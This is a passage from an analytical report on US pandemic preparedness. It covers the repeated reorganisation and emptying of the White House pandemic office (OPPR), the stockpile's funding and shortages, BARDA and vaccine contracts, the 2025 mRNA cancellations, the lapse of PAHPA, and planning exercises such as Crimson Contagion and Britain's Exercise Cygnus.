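| 1998–2001 | Health adviser on Clinton's NSC | Bush administration dropped the post |
| After the 2001 anthrax letters, to 2009 | Biodefence directorate, Homeland Security Council | Obama merged the two councils' staffs |
| 2009 to the Ebola epidemic | Part of a broader directorate | Ebola reached the United States |
| After Ebola, to 2018 | Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense | Bolton merged it with another directorate |
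| 2018–2021 | Part of a directorate for weapons of mass destruction | Biden restored the separate directorate |
| 2021–2025 | NSC directorate, joined by OPPR in 2023 | Staff left under Trump |
| Mid-2025 to July 2026 | Almost nobody | White House made two appointments |

With each reorganisation, the office lost people who knew whom to call in the agencies. New presidents reorganise the White House staff for many reasons, so these changes don't prove that any of them was indifferent to pandemics.

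### The 2018 dispute

Donald Trump's first administration at first kept Obama's directorate and appointed Timothy Ziemer, a retired rear admiral who had run the government's malaria programme, to lead it. John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018 and began shrinking the NSC staff. Ziemer left in May, the same week the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an Ebola outbreak, and Bolton didn't replace him. Most of the remaining team joined a directorate that also covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

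The public argument began two years later, once COVID-19 was spreading. Beth Cameron, who had run the directorate under Obama, wrote in the *Washington Post* in March 2020 that Trump had closed it. She argued that the country had lost a unit whose only job was to watch for outbreaks and a senior official who could quickly get a warning to the top of the government.

Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate, replied in the same newspaper three days later that the NSC had grown far too large under Obama, and that one team made sense because natural outbreaks, biological weapons and arms control require overlapping expertise. The directorate's staff had written a national biodefence strategy in 2018 and an executive order on influenza vaccines in 2019, and had coordinated the American response to Ebola in Congo. Bolton also denied that the merger had weakened biodefence.

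The two accounts are mostly compatible. Bolton abolished the separate office and its senior post, but the duties and some of the staff survived. The accounts disagree about whether a merged team is good enough. Morrison's list is decent evidence that work continued. But government auditors found in February 2020 that the 2018 strategy still had no clear process for agencies to make joint decisions, which a coordinating staff is supposed to arrange.

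The merged team seems to have recognized the threat of COVID-19 early. The *New York Times* reported in April 2020 that the NSC office tracking pandemics received intelligence in early January that the virus would reach the United States, and within weeks was raising options such as keeping people home from work. Trump avoided such steps until March. A separate directorate might have prepared the agencies better, but Trump would still have decided whether to act on its warnings.

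Joe Biden restored the directorate in January 2021 and Cameron returned to lead it. A separate White House team ran the COVID-19 response.

### What Congress created in 2022

Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, wanted an office that a president couldn't remove with a staff reshuffle. Their PREVENT Pandemics Act created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) inside the Executive Office of the President. The act became law on 29 December 2022 as part of a large spending bill, without the independent COVID-19 commission they had also proposed.

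The law, in the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, gives the director a long list of duties. The director must:

- serve as the president's principal adviser on pandemics and sit on both the NSC and the Domestic Policy Council;
- give departments "strategic direction" and help settle which of them does what;
- chair a regular working group that includes the health, homeland security and defence departments and the White House budget office;
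- co-chair, with the health secretary, the body that plans the country's medical countermeasures;
- oversee drills and the reviews that follow them, and see that agencies act on the findings as far as feasible;
- report to the president and Congress every two years on threats, gaps and plans.

OPPR's director has large duties but little power to carry them out. The director can borrow an agency's staff only if the agency agrees, and must consult the budget office but can't block an agency's budget request. The White House drug policy director, by contrast, reviews agencies' drug budgets and can declare them inadequate. OPPR's influence would therefore depend on whether agencies believed its director spoke for the president.

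OPPR took almost seven months to open. It began work on 21 July 2023 and absorbed the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox, according to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023). Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired Air Force major general, became its first director in August.

Friedrichs had no budget for OPPR. *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*, a CNN report by Goodman from early 2025, describes an office staffed by people on loan from agencies that kept paying their salaries. Friedrichs estimated that carrying out all of the office's legal duties would cost about $6.8 million, less than 1 percent of BARDA's budget. Congress later added some money to the White House's general account but never set any aside for OPPR.

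Accounts of OPPR's peak size differ. NOTUS reports 15 employees in 2024, while Goodman reports about 20. A former co-leader of the office, writing in Think Global Health, a site run by the Council on Foreign Relations, says it had more than 20. The gap may be due to borrowed staff, who worked for OPPR but were not on its payroll. All of these counts are below the legal maximum of 25 employees.

Bird flu took up much of the office's time. After the virus appeared in dairy cattle, Friedrichs held daily calls with CDC, the Agriculture Department, ASPR, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The calls later dropped to three a week and then to one. Friedrichs said the calls gave everyone the same facts and the reasons for each decision. The office also wrote a playbook for biological incidents and helped set up a programme for testing milk.

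### How OPPR emptied

Trump told *Time* magazine in 2024 that he would probably disband the office. He thought it expensive and possibly wasteful, because pandemics are hard to predict. Cost is a weak objection to an office that needed $6.8 million. The difficulty of prediction is a stronger objection, since a government can appoint a coordinator once it knows what it is facing, as Obama did with Klain.

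Trump didn't try to repeal the law. His order of 20 January 2025 on the NSC's structure gave OPPR's director a seat, but he didn't appoint a director. The new administration inherited six of the office's staff, and all six had left by the end of June, according to Think Global Health. The White House also took down OPPR's web pages.

Reporters have disagreed about whether Gerald Parker, a veterinarian and former commander of the Army's infectious disease laboratory, ever ran OPPR. CBS News reported in February 2025 that he would, and NOTUS still described him as its appointed head in July 2026. The better evidence suggests that he never held the post. Goodman gave his title in early 2025 as senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response, an NSC job. In *Tumult at FDA and the White House pandemic-preparedness office*, a newsletter from the health news site STAT, Wilkerson (2025) reported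 that the White House had never formally made him head of OPPR and had never corrected the stories saying he was. The former co-leader of OPPR says the same.

Parker inherited some of OPPR's work and supervised one of its staff, according to STAT's report on his resignation. He left in July 2025 after about six months, which left OPPR and the NSC directorate without leaders. By Wilkerson's account, the two offices then had one part-time employee between them.

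Critics said that nobody in the White House had the job of getting the administration's biosecurity staff to agree. A White House spokesperson replied that thousands of people across the administration worked on biosecurity. That was surely true, and agencies do most of the work of preparedness, but it didn't answer the criticism.

There is also a reasonable case for putting the work in the NSC. Raj Panjabi, who led the NSC directorate under Biden, told CNN that the council has a strong decision-making process and access to computer systems that other White House staff lack. He also welcomed having one person in one office handle both global and domestic threats, which the Biden arrangement had divided. Murray objected that Congress had deliberately made OPPR separate so that it would answer to Congress. The public could also request OPPR's records, while the law shields the NSC's from disclosure.

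### Brenner's five months

In early July 2026 the White House put Sara Brenner, a public health doctor and former FDA official, in charge of OPPR. She was on loan from HHS, where she had advised Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the NSC as director for bioresponse. In *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team*, Benen (2026) counted two people at OPPR, but only Brenner worked there.

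The White House told NOTUS that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were sharing the work to cover both global and domestic needs. This could be sensible, because a pandemic affects borders, schools and hospitals as well as foreign policy. But it also recreates inside the White House the problem that OPPR was meant to solve among the agencies, unless one council has the last word, and the spokesperson didn't say which one did.

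Former officials thought well of both appointees but doubted that two people could do the job. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still urged Trump to restore White House capacity and update the national strategies. On 10 November, KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* listed Brenner as OPPR's director and the post of US coordinator for global health security as vacant.

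On 30 November Kennedy made Brenner acting head of the FDA. Neither the Associated Press report *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (ABC News, 2026) nor *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief* (Bettelheim, 2026) named a successor at OPPR. So at the start of December 2026, the only official known to work there had taken on one of the most demanding jobs in American health policy, which would leave her little time for OPPR even if she kept both titles.

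### Why the law didn't protect the office

Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, told CNN that a president can't dismantle an agency that Congress has set up. That is correct, and OPPR still exists in law. But the statute lets the director appoint up to 25 people without requiring a minimum. The president chooses the director without a Senate vote, and the law sets no deadline for filling a vacancy.

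Some duties are firmer. The director "shall" send Congress a report every two years, and the second was due at the end of June 2026. OPPR had no staff then, and Brenner arrived a few days later.

Enforcing even the firm duties would take a lawsuit, and it is hard to see who could bring one. American courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A measles patient would struggle to prove that a fully staffed OPPR would have prevented the infection. Members of Congress usually can't sue either, because the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that a loss of power by Congress as a whole doesn't injure individual legislators in the required way.

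The states that sued to keep their CDC preparedness grants in 2025 could show the court exactly how much money they had lost. OPPR distributes no funding, so no one could show a similar loss when it closed.

American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, filed requests in July for the government's current pandemic plans, records of OPPR's meetings and Brenner's messages about disease threats. The requests can't force the government to hire staff for the office, but they may reveal what it has been doing.

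Congress has stronger tools, such as giving OPPR its own budget line, requiring a minimum number of staff, or holding up something else that the president wants. Democrats, Murray's party, take control of the Senate in January 2027 and will then have the power to call hearings. All of these steps take time and bargaining power, and few legislators will use much of either on an office that most voters have never heard of.

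### The overdue research policy

As the White House offices emptied, a policy on gain-of-function research fell far behind schedule. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order to end federal funding for "dangerous" experiments that make pathogens more harmful. The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to write the detailed rules. A Biden policy on the same subject was due to take effect the next day, and research institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

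The 120 days ran out on 2 September. Later that month the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that no policy had appeared and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virology. The delay therefore hurt both the people who wanted a ban and the scientists who needed to know what research they could do.

OSTP approved the policy on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, and the administration released it eight days later, nearly eleven months late. The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work and for some research abroad. Researchers, institutions and funders must each confirm that a project is allowed before it starts, and an independent body will review potentially dangerous proposals.

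The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research mostly exempts work done purely on computers, even if it designs new biological agents. Instead, OSTP will convene agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). This adds to the White House's coordination work, which it has few people to do.

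A former official told NOTUS that the policy was late because the people working on it at the NSC and OSTP kept leaving. Parker, who resigned before the 120 days were up, had headed the advisory board that drafted recommendations for the Biden rules, so his departure probably slowed the work. The government's AI testing centre has also had trouble keeping leaders.

Biden's officials were also slow. That board finished its recommendations in March 2023, and the policy came out about 14 months later, in May 2024, even though OPPR was open for most of that time. Trump's version came out a little under 15 months after the order. Deciding which experiments to ban is hard, and 120 days was probably never realistic. Turnover may have caused some of the delay, but the comparison suggests that a full staff would also have missed the deadline by a wide margin.

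### The outbreaks of 2026

By July 2026 the second Trump administration had faced record measles numbers, hantavirus on a cruise ship, a parasite on lettuce that made thousands of Americans ill, and an Ebola epidemic in Congo that was on course to become the largest ever recorded. Public health experts called the response slow or inadequate. The White House said it had brought in Brenner to help.

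It is hard to say how much OPPR's absence contributed. AJMC noted that CDC had no permanent director for about a year, until the Senate confirmed Erica Schwartz in August. The agency was also short of staff, and states were waiting for grants. Measles spreads mainly where too few children have been vaccinated, a problem that White House meetings cannot fix in a few weeks. Ebola is a better test because the response involves diplomats, border officials, hospitals and drug developers, but American help abroad had also shrunk.

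Little is publicly known about who made the decisions. Friedrichs's team gave its playbook to the NSC before OPPR closed. One former official believed the administration had consulted the playbook but didn't know how closely anyone was following it.

### Do these offices change outcomes?

Most of the evidence on whether these offices made a difference is testimony from people who worked in them, who have an obvious interest in the answer. The former co-leader of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) credits it with speeding up tests and countermeasures, replenishing the national stockpile and leading the domestic response to mpox. Other agencies did most of the work in each case, and nobody can observe what they would have done without OPPR's involvement. A proper comparison is close to impossible with one White House and a handful of outbreaks, each of a different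 disease.

The bird flu response is the best-documented test of OPPR, and the results were mixed. Agencies shared information, and human cases remained few. But the virus had reached more than 900 dairy herds in 16 states by January 2025, and national milk testing began only in December 2024, almost nine months after the first detection. Farmers had reasons to avoid testing, and the Agriculture Department and the states held most of the power to require it. OPPR could bring all of them together every day, but it could not compel any of them to act.

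The strongest argument for such an office may be its low cost. In 2019, the White House estimated that pandemic influenza had a 4 percent yearly risk and that each early week of vaccine delay would cost $41 billion. On those figures, saving one week has an expected value of $1.64 billion a year, so an office costing $6.8 million a year would pay for itself by bringing the vaccine forward about 40 minutes. If a week is worth only a tenth as much, as may be the case for a vaccine that arrives months into the pandemic, the office would have to save about seven hours.

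This calculation depends on the office saving time. If the president ignores the coordinator, agencies have one more person to brief, and layers of bureaucracy helped slow FEMA after Hurricane Katrina. The $6.8 million pays for meetings and drafts, but a president may not act on them promptly. In early 2020, the NSC's pandemic staff put the options in writing weeks before Trump acted on them.

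## Stockpiles, vaccine contracts and response plans between emergencies

When Trump acted in March 2020, federal officials turned to supplies that earlier administrations had bought, but much of what they needed had run out or stopped working. Medicines expire, companies close production lines that have no orders, and people who practised a plan move to other jobs. Staying ready therefore costs money every year, including the many years without an emergency.

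### The Strategic National Stockpile

The Clinton administration, worried about biological terrorism, set up a national reserve of medicines in 1999 with $51 million from Congress. CDC ran it until 2018, when ASPR took over. The reserve may be the only source of some medical countermeasures, according to ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026).

Shelf life limits how large such a reserve can be:

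stock that a budget can sustain = yearly spending on replacements × average shelf life

In 2019 the stockpile's contents were worth roughly $8 billion and its annual budget was $610 million. Replacing everything would have taken about 13 years even if the whole budget had gone to replacements, but manufacturers usually give medicines a shelf life of two to five years.

Officials have ways to reduce the cost of replacing expired stock. The FDA tests stored drugs and lets agencies keep the ones that are still good. Lyon, Taylor and colleagues reported in 2006 that 88 percent of the 3,005 batches in one such programme could stay in use for at least another year, and the average extension was five and a half years. Some manufacturers also store the government's supply themselves and sell the older units to ordinary customers before they expire, which works only for products that have such customers.

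The stockpile once held more than 20 million doses of Jynneos, a smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox. When mpox reached the United States in May 2022, the stockpile had about 2,400 usable doses, according to the *New York Times*. Emergent BioSolutions, which sells a rival smallpox vaccine, complains in its *PAHPA Position Paper* (2023) that the stockpile let much of its smallpox vaccine expire without any plan to replace it. That goes too far, because the government had ordered a freeze-dried version that would keep longer and owned a large amount of Jynneos in bulk form in Denmark. But the manufacturer still had to put the bulk vaccine into vials, which took months, and officials needed doses sooner.

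After Bush's influenza programme, the stockpile had roughly 100 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles. It released about 85 million during the H1N1 pandemic of 2009 and never replaced most of them. Its annual budget then fell from about $596 million in 2010 to $478 million in 2013. Managers gave priority to drugs that nobody else would buy and assumed that hospitals could get masks from their usual suppliers, which would have been true in most emergencies.

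For most of the 2010s, the stockpile spent nearly half of its budget on anthrax vaccine from Emergent, the *New York Times* reported in 2021. There was a case for buying it: anthrax letters had killed five people in 2001, the Department of Homeland Security had formally named anthrax as a threat, and Emergent was the only approved supplier. But masks cost under a dollar each, and replacing all 85 million would have cost about a third of one year's spending on anthrax vaccine.

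In March 2020 the stockpile had about 12 million usable N95 respirators and another 5 million that had expired. More than 2,000 of its ventilators were out of service because a maintenance contract had lapsed the previous summer. By early April it had shipped about 90 percent of its protective equipment.

HHS estimated the country might need 3.5 billion respirators in a year-long severe pandemic. Even if the stockpile had replaced everything it released in 2009, it would have held less than 3 percent of that number. Restocking would have given hospitals a few more weeks, which would have mattered a great deal to nurses who were reusing masks. But only new production could have met the full demand, and most of the factories were in Asia.

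### The stockpile since COVID-19

Emergency funding refilled the stockpile. By January 2022 it held more than 750 million N95 respirators, and the Biden administration gave 400 million of them to the public.

The second Trump administration wants states to store more of the ordinary supplies. After an executive order of 18 March 2025, the federal stockpile started a programme to help states, tribes and territories build reserves of commercially available goods, such as protective equipment. ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program* describes these reserves as a supplement to the federal stockpile, which would concentrate on specialised products.

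Local storage gets masks to a hospital faster, and a state can pass older stock to its own hospitals before it expires. A single national reserve can send everything to whichever state has a hurricane, but this helps less in a pandemic, when every state needs masks in the same month. In spring 2020, though, states without reserves bid against one another for the same shipments, and the poorer ones will find it hardest to build reserves now. Andy Pickett, who runs emergency preparedness at Pennsylvania's health department, said at a panel in early 2026 that states would need clear expectations and time. Murphy (2026) reports the discussion for the association of state health officials in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*.

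The federal stockpile is short of money even for the specialised products. In the July 2026 budget estimate, ASPR says funding has not kept pace with the cost of everything the stockpile is supposed to hold, and estimates a shortfall of $4.2 billion over 2027 to 2029. That figure assumes funding of $750 million a year, the amount the president requested for 2026. Congress provided $1 billion, and at that level the shortfall would be about $3.5 billion. At either level, the stockpile would get less than half of what ASPR thinks it needs.

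### Why a vaccine with one buyer needs a contract

A company that develops an anthrax vaccine has one major customer, the government. Suppose that development costs $400 million, each dose then costs $5 to make, and the government wants 40 million doses. The company needs $15 a dose to break even. But once it has spent the $400 million, it would rather sell at $6 than not sell, and the government knows this. Managers who expect to be left with such a low price won't start developing the vaccine.

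A purchase contract signed before the work begins solves this problem, but the price has to allow for the risk of failure. If half of such projects fail, the company needs $25 a dose, because sales from the successful projects have to cover the cost of the failed ones too.

Congress accepted this reasoning in the Project BioShield Act of 2004, for which it had set aside $5.6 billion over ten years. The act let HHS promise to buy a product still years from approval and pay on delivery. That November HHS promised a small California company, VaxGen, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had to finance the development itself, ran into technical problems and missed a deadline for starting a trial. HHS cancelled the contract in December 2006.

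The promise had guaranteed VaxGen a buyer but left it to find the money for several years of laboratory work. Congress created BARDA the same month to pay companies during development, and allowed BioShield to pay them for reaching milestones. This moved some of the risk of failure from investors to taxpayers, who now pay for projects that never produce anything. By March 2026, BARDA-supported products had received 110 FDA approvals and clearances, up from 86 in January 2024.

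An approved product can still become unavailable. BARDA or BioShield pays for development and the first purchases, and the stockpile is then supposed to take over purchasing with its own annual budget. As of July 2026, two products had recently made that move, and up to eleven more were due to follow by 2029. ASPR warns that if the stockpile's budget can't cover them, products without a commercial market "may be lost", along with the money already spent on developing them.

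BioShield's funding has also become less secure. When the ten-year fund ran out, Congress began funding the program year by year. In 2025 it provided $825 million, about half of the $1.63 billion that officials had estimated they needed, according to the Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025). The alliance represents companies that sell these products, but the estimate came from the government. A company deciding whether to begin an eight-year project has to guess how much Congress will provide in each of those years.

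A guaranteed purchase can also leave the government dependent on one seller. Emergent's predecessor bought the anthrax vaccine business from the state of Michigan in 1998, when a dose cost the government about $3. By 2010 the price was about $30, but if officials stopped buying, the only American production line might close.

### The low-cost ventilator

BARDA's contract for cheap ventilators was sensible but failed for reasons unrelated to science. After the 2005 bird flu scare, officials worked out that a severe pandemic would leave the country tens of thousands of ventilators short. Hospital models cost about $10,000 and needed trained specialists to run them, so the government wanted a simple portable one for under $3,000.

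In 2010 the US government hired Newport Medical Instruments, a small Californian manufacturer, for about $6 million and planned to buy up to 40,000 ventilators. Newport delivered working prototypes in 2011 and expected to apply for approval in 2013. In 2012 a much larger company, Covidien, bought Newport for just over $100 million. Covidien already sold more expensive ventilators. It asked the government for more money, and in 2014 it said it wanted to leave the contract because the project wasn't profitable enough.

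Former officials and rival manufacturers told the *New York Times* in 2020 that they suspected Covidien had bought Newport to keep a cheap competitor off the market. Covidien denied this and said the prototype would not have met the government's specifications. The deal's motive is hard to establish, but the contract was weak because about $6 million gave the government very little hold over a company worth billions.

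BARDA started again with Philips, whose design won approval in July 2019. The government ordered 10,000 ventilators in December. None had arrived when COVID-19 patients began to fill hospitals in New York, more than a decade after officials had identified the shortage.

### Operation Warp Speed and the research behind it

Operation Warp Speed, which the Trump administration announced in May 2020, applied the same purchasing ideas with far more money. HHS and the Defense Department backed six vaccine candidates that used three different technologies, so that one technical failure could not end the programme. The government spent about $18 billion in 2020, and companies manufactured doses while the trials were still running, although the doses of any vaccine that failed its trial would have been wasted.

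The terms varied with what each company needed. Moderna, which had never sold a product, received close to $1 billion for development and $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. Pfizer declined development money and accepted only a commitment to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorised the vaccine.

The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Two other candidates, from AstraZeneca and from Sanofi and GSK, never reached American patients, and Novavax's was not authorised until July 2022. A programme that funds several candidates should expect some to fail. Officials had promised to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 but reached about 3 million, partly because state health departments had little money to run clinics.

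The speed depended on research that the government had funded for years with no pandemic under way. While working on MERS, a coronavirus that appeared in 2012, scientists at NIH had learned how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. They published the method in 2017 and were already working with Moderna. The Defense Department had begun funding Moderna in 2013, and BARDA had paid it to develop an mRNA vaccine against Zika.

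A 2023 *BMJ* study by Lalani, Nagar and colleagues found that at least $31.9 billion of public money went into the mRNA vaccines, of which only $337 million, or about 1 percent, was spent before the pandemic. Without that early research, the government could have bought much less with the rest. But it also funded plenty of vaccine research in those years that led nowhere, and nobody knew in 2013 whether the mRNA research would succeed, so the study doesn't show that any $337 million of research would be as valuable.

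### The mRNA cancellations of 2025

On 5 August 2025 HHS announced that BARDA would wind down its work on mRNA vaccines, ending 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. It terminated contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed the mRNA work from several others, and rejected proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi and other companies. It let a few late-stage contracts finish. In May the department had revoked Moderna's nearly $600 million contract for a bird flu vaccine, as The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* noted.

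Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He wanted to move the money to vaccines he considered safer and that would keep working as viruses mutate, including older designs based on whole viruses.

Protection against catching COVID-19 fades within months of an mRNA vaccination, and new variants evade it. But the vaccines greatly reduced severe illness and death, which is what a government most wants from them in a pandemic. Changing viruses are also a problem for older vaccine technology, since ordinary flu vaccines usually prevent less than half of infections.

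Later events have weakened the claim about flu. Moderna's trial in about 40,000 adults aged 50 and over found 27 percent fewer flu cases with its mRNA vaccine than with a standard one. The FDA refused to review the application in early 2026, reversed that decision a week later and approved the vaccine that August, according to CIDRAP's *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval*. The approval is provisional for people over 65, pending more evidence.

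Critics of the cancellations worried mainly about speed. Manufacturers can redesign an mRNA vaccine as soon as they have a virus's genetic sequence, which saves months compared with growing flu vaccine in eggs. On the White House's 2019 figures, saving one early week in a flu pandemic is worth about $1.6 billion a year on average, more than three times the value of the cancelled projects. Scott Hensley, a University of Pennsylvania immunologist who was developing an mRNA flu vaccine, called the cancellations "a bad day for science" (Edwards, 2025, *RFK Jr. Cancels $500M in mRNA Vaccine Research Projects*). Madad argued in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* that the decision put millions of lives at risk.

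The cancellations did not end American mRNA manufacturing, so that comparison doesn't settle the matter. Moderna and Pfizer still have factories, paid for partly by COVID-19 vaccine sales, and Moderna now also has a flu vaccine to sell. A better argument for the government than Kennedy's is that a technology with commercial customers needs public money less than one without them.

It doesn't work for the bird flu vaccine, which has no ordinary market until a pandemic starts. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, agreed in December 2025 to put up to $54 million into Moderna's vaccine, less than a tenth of what HHS had withdrawn.

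The cancellations may do more damage by changing what companies expect from federal contracts. These contracts generally let the government withdraw at any time and pay only for work already done. Companies have long accepted this because cancellations on this scale were rare. A firm that has watched BARDA drop 22 projects for reasons most specialists reject will want more money up front, or will work on something else. Earlier-stage research may also shrink. Managers at NIAID, the NIH institute that helped design Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, told staff to remove biodefence and pandemic preparedness from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

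### PAHPA and its expiry dates

The main preparedness law, PAHPA, also has to be renewed, and the less attention Congress was paying to a crisis, the longer it has taken to renew it. The Congressional Research Service traces each version of the law to the emergencies that preceded it.

| Year | Preceding emergencies | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | September 11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina, bird flu | Put HHS in charge of the federal medical response; created BARDA |
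| 2013 | H1N1 influenza | Medical needs of children; FDA powers over countermeasures |
| 2019 | Ebola, Zika | Renewed CDC's infectious disease programmes |
| 2022 (separate law) | COVID-19 | White House pandemic office; supply chains; outbreak forecasting |

The 2006 law responded to specific failures. On September 11, for example, some federal medical teams waited at staging areas because nobody had told them where to go, according to ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026). Later versions addressed gaps that the latest outbreak had exposed. The 2013 version covered children's needs because H1N1 had hit children hard.

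Congress renewed the law about a year and a half late in 2013 and nine months late in 2019. Many of the law's provisions expired again in September 2023, and more than three years later Congress still hasn't passed a full renewal.

In 2023 the parties disagreed about what belonged in the bill. The Senate committee wanted it to address drug shortages, which Republican leaders on the House committee thought were a separate subject. In January 2024 the Association of American Medical Colleges joined 125 other organisations in asking for a five-year renewal. Negotiators put a renewal into a large spending bill that December, but Congress removed it, along with much else, after members of President-elect Trump's transition team objected to the spending bill's size.

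Congress was under little pressure to act because it kept funding the programmes anyway, as Axios' *The expiring programs Congress needs to address* (2024) noted. Seven provisions did need extending, and Congress has repeatedly extended them for a few months or a year at a time. They now expire on 31 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* (2026). One of them lets HHS quickly hire extra medical staff in an emergency. Another lets competing companies discuss countermeasures with the government without breaking antitrust law.

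On 24 November 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a new renewal bill in the House. *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the lapse has created uncertainty for health agencies and suppliers. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

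The main harm from the lapse is probably that Congress hasn't revised the law to take account of the past three years. Paragon Health Institute, a conservative research group, wants a different revision, arguing that Congress should use the renewal to remove duplicate programmes and limit officials' emergency powers. One reason for expiry dates is that they give critics like these more chances to change a law.

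### The 2016 playbook

A written plan costs far less than a stockpile, but a government may still have no plan, ignore the one it has, or have planned for a different kind of event. These failures need different remedies, though critics of the COVID-19 response often treat them as one. For example, writing another plan won't help if officials don't read the existing one.

Obama's National Security Council staff wrote a 69-page playbook in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic. For each stage of an outbreak, it lists questions that officials should ask and the agencies that should answer them. For example, officials should ask whether health workers have enough protective equipment and, if not, whether to release some from the stockpile. The playbook lists coronaviruses among the threats.

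On 13 January 2017, a week before Trump's inauguration, Obama's team took about 30 incoming officials through several imaginary crises. One was a flu pandemic that started in Asia and left the United States short of ventilators and antiviral drugs. By the time COVID-19 arrived, about two-thirds of the Trump officials who attended had left the administration, according to Politico.

Politico published the playbook in March 2020 and reported that the administration had not followed it. An NSC official replied that the playbook was dated and that newer plans had replaced it. HHS named several, including a 2018 national biodefence strategy and a 2018 crisis plan for pandemics. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that Obama had left no plan, but withdrew the claim within days.

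The administration's reply was partly fair. New governments often replace old plans, and Trump's officials had never formally adopted the playbook. But the 2018 crisis plan was written mainly for influenza, and officials did not finish adapting it to COVID-19 until 13 March 2020, more than seven weeks after the first confirmed American case. The playbook's questions about masks and testing would have been useful in January, though it is much less certain that any senior official would have acted on the answers.

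### Crimson Contagion

The Trump administration ran its own large exercise in 2019. From January to August, HHS simulated a flu pandemic with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, and dozens of local health departments and hospitals. In the scenario, tourists caught a new H7N9 influenza virus in China and flew home, and one of them started the American outbreak in Chicago. The planners' model projected that 110 million Americans would fall ill, 7.7 million would need hospital care and 586,000 would die. The US death toll from COVID-19 passed 586,000 in about May 2021.

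Participants found many of the problems that appeared a few months later:

- HHS had neither enough money nor clear legal authority to lead the whole government's response.
- Officials disagreed about what HHS should do and what FEMA, the federal disaster agency, should do.
- American factories couldn't make enough masks, syringes and other supplies.
- States didn't know how to ask for federal equipment, or how the government would divide it.
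- Cities and states made different decisions about closing schools.

HHS completed a draft report in October 2019 and the final version in January 2020, which left almost no time to act on it. Trump's September 2019 order on flu vaccines, which officials later cited as evidence that they took the threat seriously, dealt with vaccine technology and not with these problems. In March 2020, in the middle of the emergency, the White House moved control of the response from HHS to FEMA, which repeated the exercise's confusion on a larger scale.

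Nobody could have built mask factories between October and January, but agreeing who was in charge would have taken only a few meetings. An exercise is useful when somebody has the job of fixing the problems it reveals, and after Crimson Contagion nobody had both that job and the authority to do it.

### Britain's influenza plan

Britain ranked second, behind the United States, in the 2019 index of countries' preparedness. An influenza pandemic had long topped its official list of national risks, and the government had published a detailed strategy for one in 2011.

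In October 2016 about 950 officials took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the seventh week of a severe flu pandemic. The report concluded that British plans and resources could not cope with the extreme demands of such a pandemic, particularly in social care, and listed 22 lessons. By June 2020 the government had fully dealt with eight of them. It had paused some of the work so that it could prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Michael Gove, the minister in charge of the no-deal preparations, later argued that they had made officials better at handling a crisis.

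Acting on the other fourteen lessons would have helped, but they were about influenza. The 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the dead. Britain had stockpiled an antiviral drug that does nothing against a coronavirus, but it had too few gowns for hospital staff and no system for large-scale contact tracing. The 2017 public risk register listed new infectious diseases separately from flu, but estimated that they would cause up to about 100 deaths.

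The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and that ministers virtually abandoned the 2011 pandemic strategy as soon as Covid-19 arrived. The inquiry accepted that influenza deserved priority but criticised officials for planning for almost nothing else.

Participants in Exercise Alice, a February 2016 simulation of a MERS outbreak in Britain, recommended studying how South Korea used quarantine and contact tracing. South Korea had rebuilt its system in response to a MERS outbreak in 2015, while Britain had only rehearsed for one.

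The strategy gave ministers few ways to slow the spread of a virus, which may have been a worse mistake than planning for influenza. A flu virus as deadly as the one in the British scenario would also have justified trying to slow its spread. A plan that began with the abilities needed in any epidemic, such as testing and isolating people, would have depended less on guessing the right virus.

### Where there was no plan

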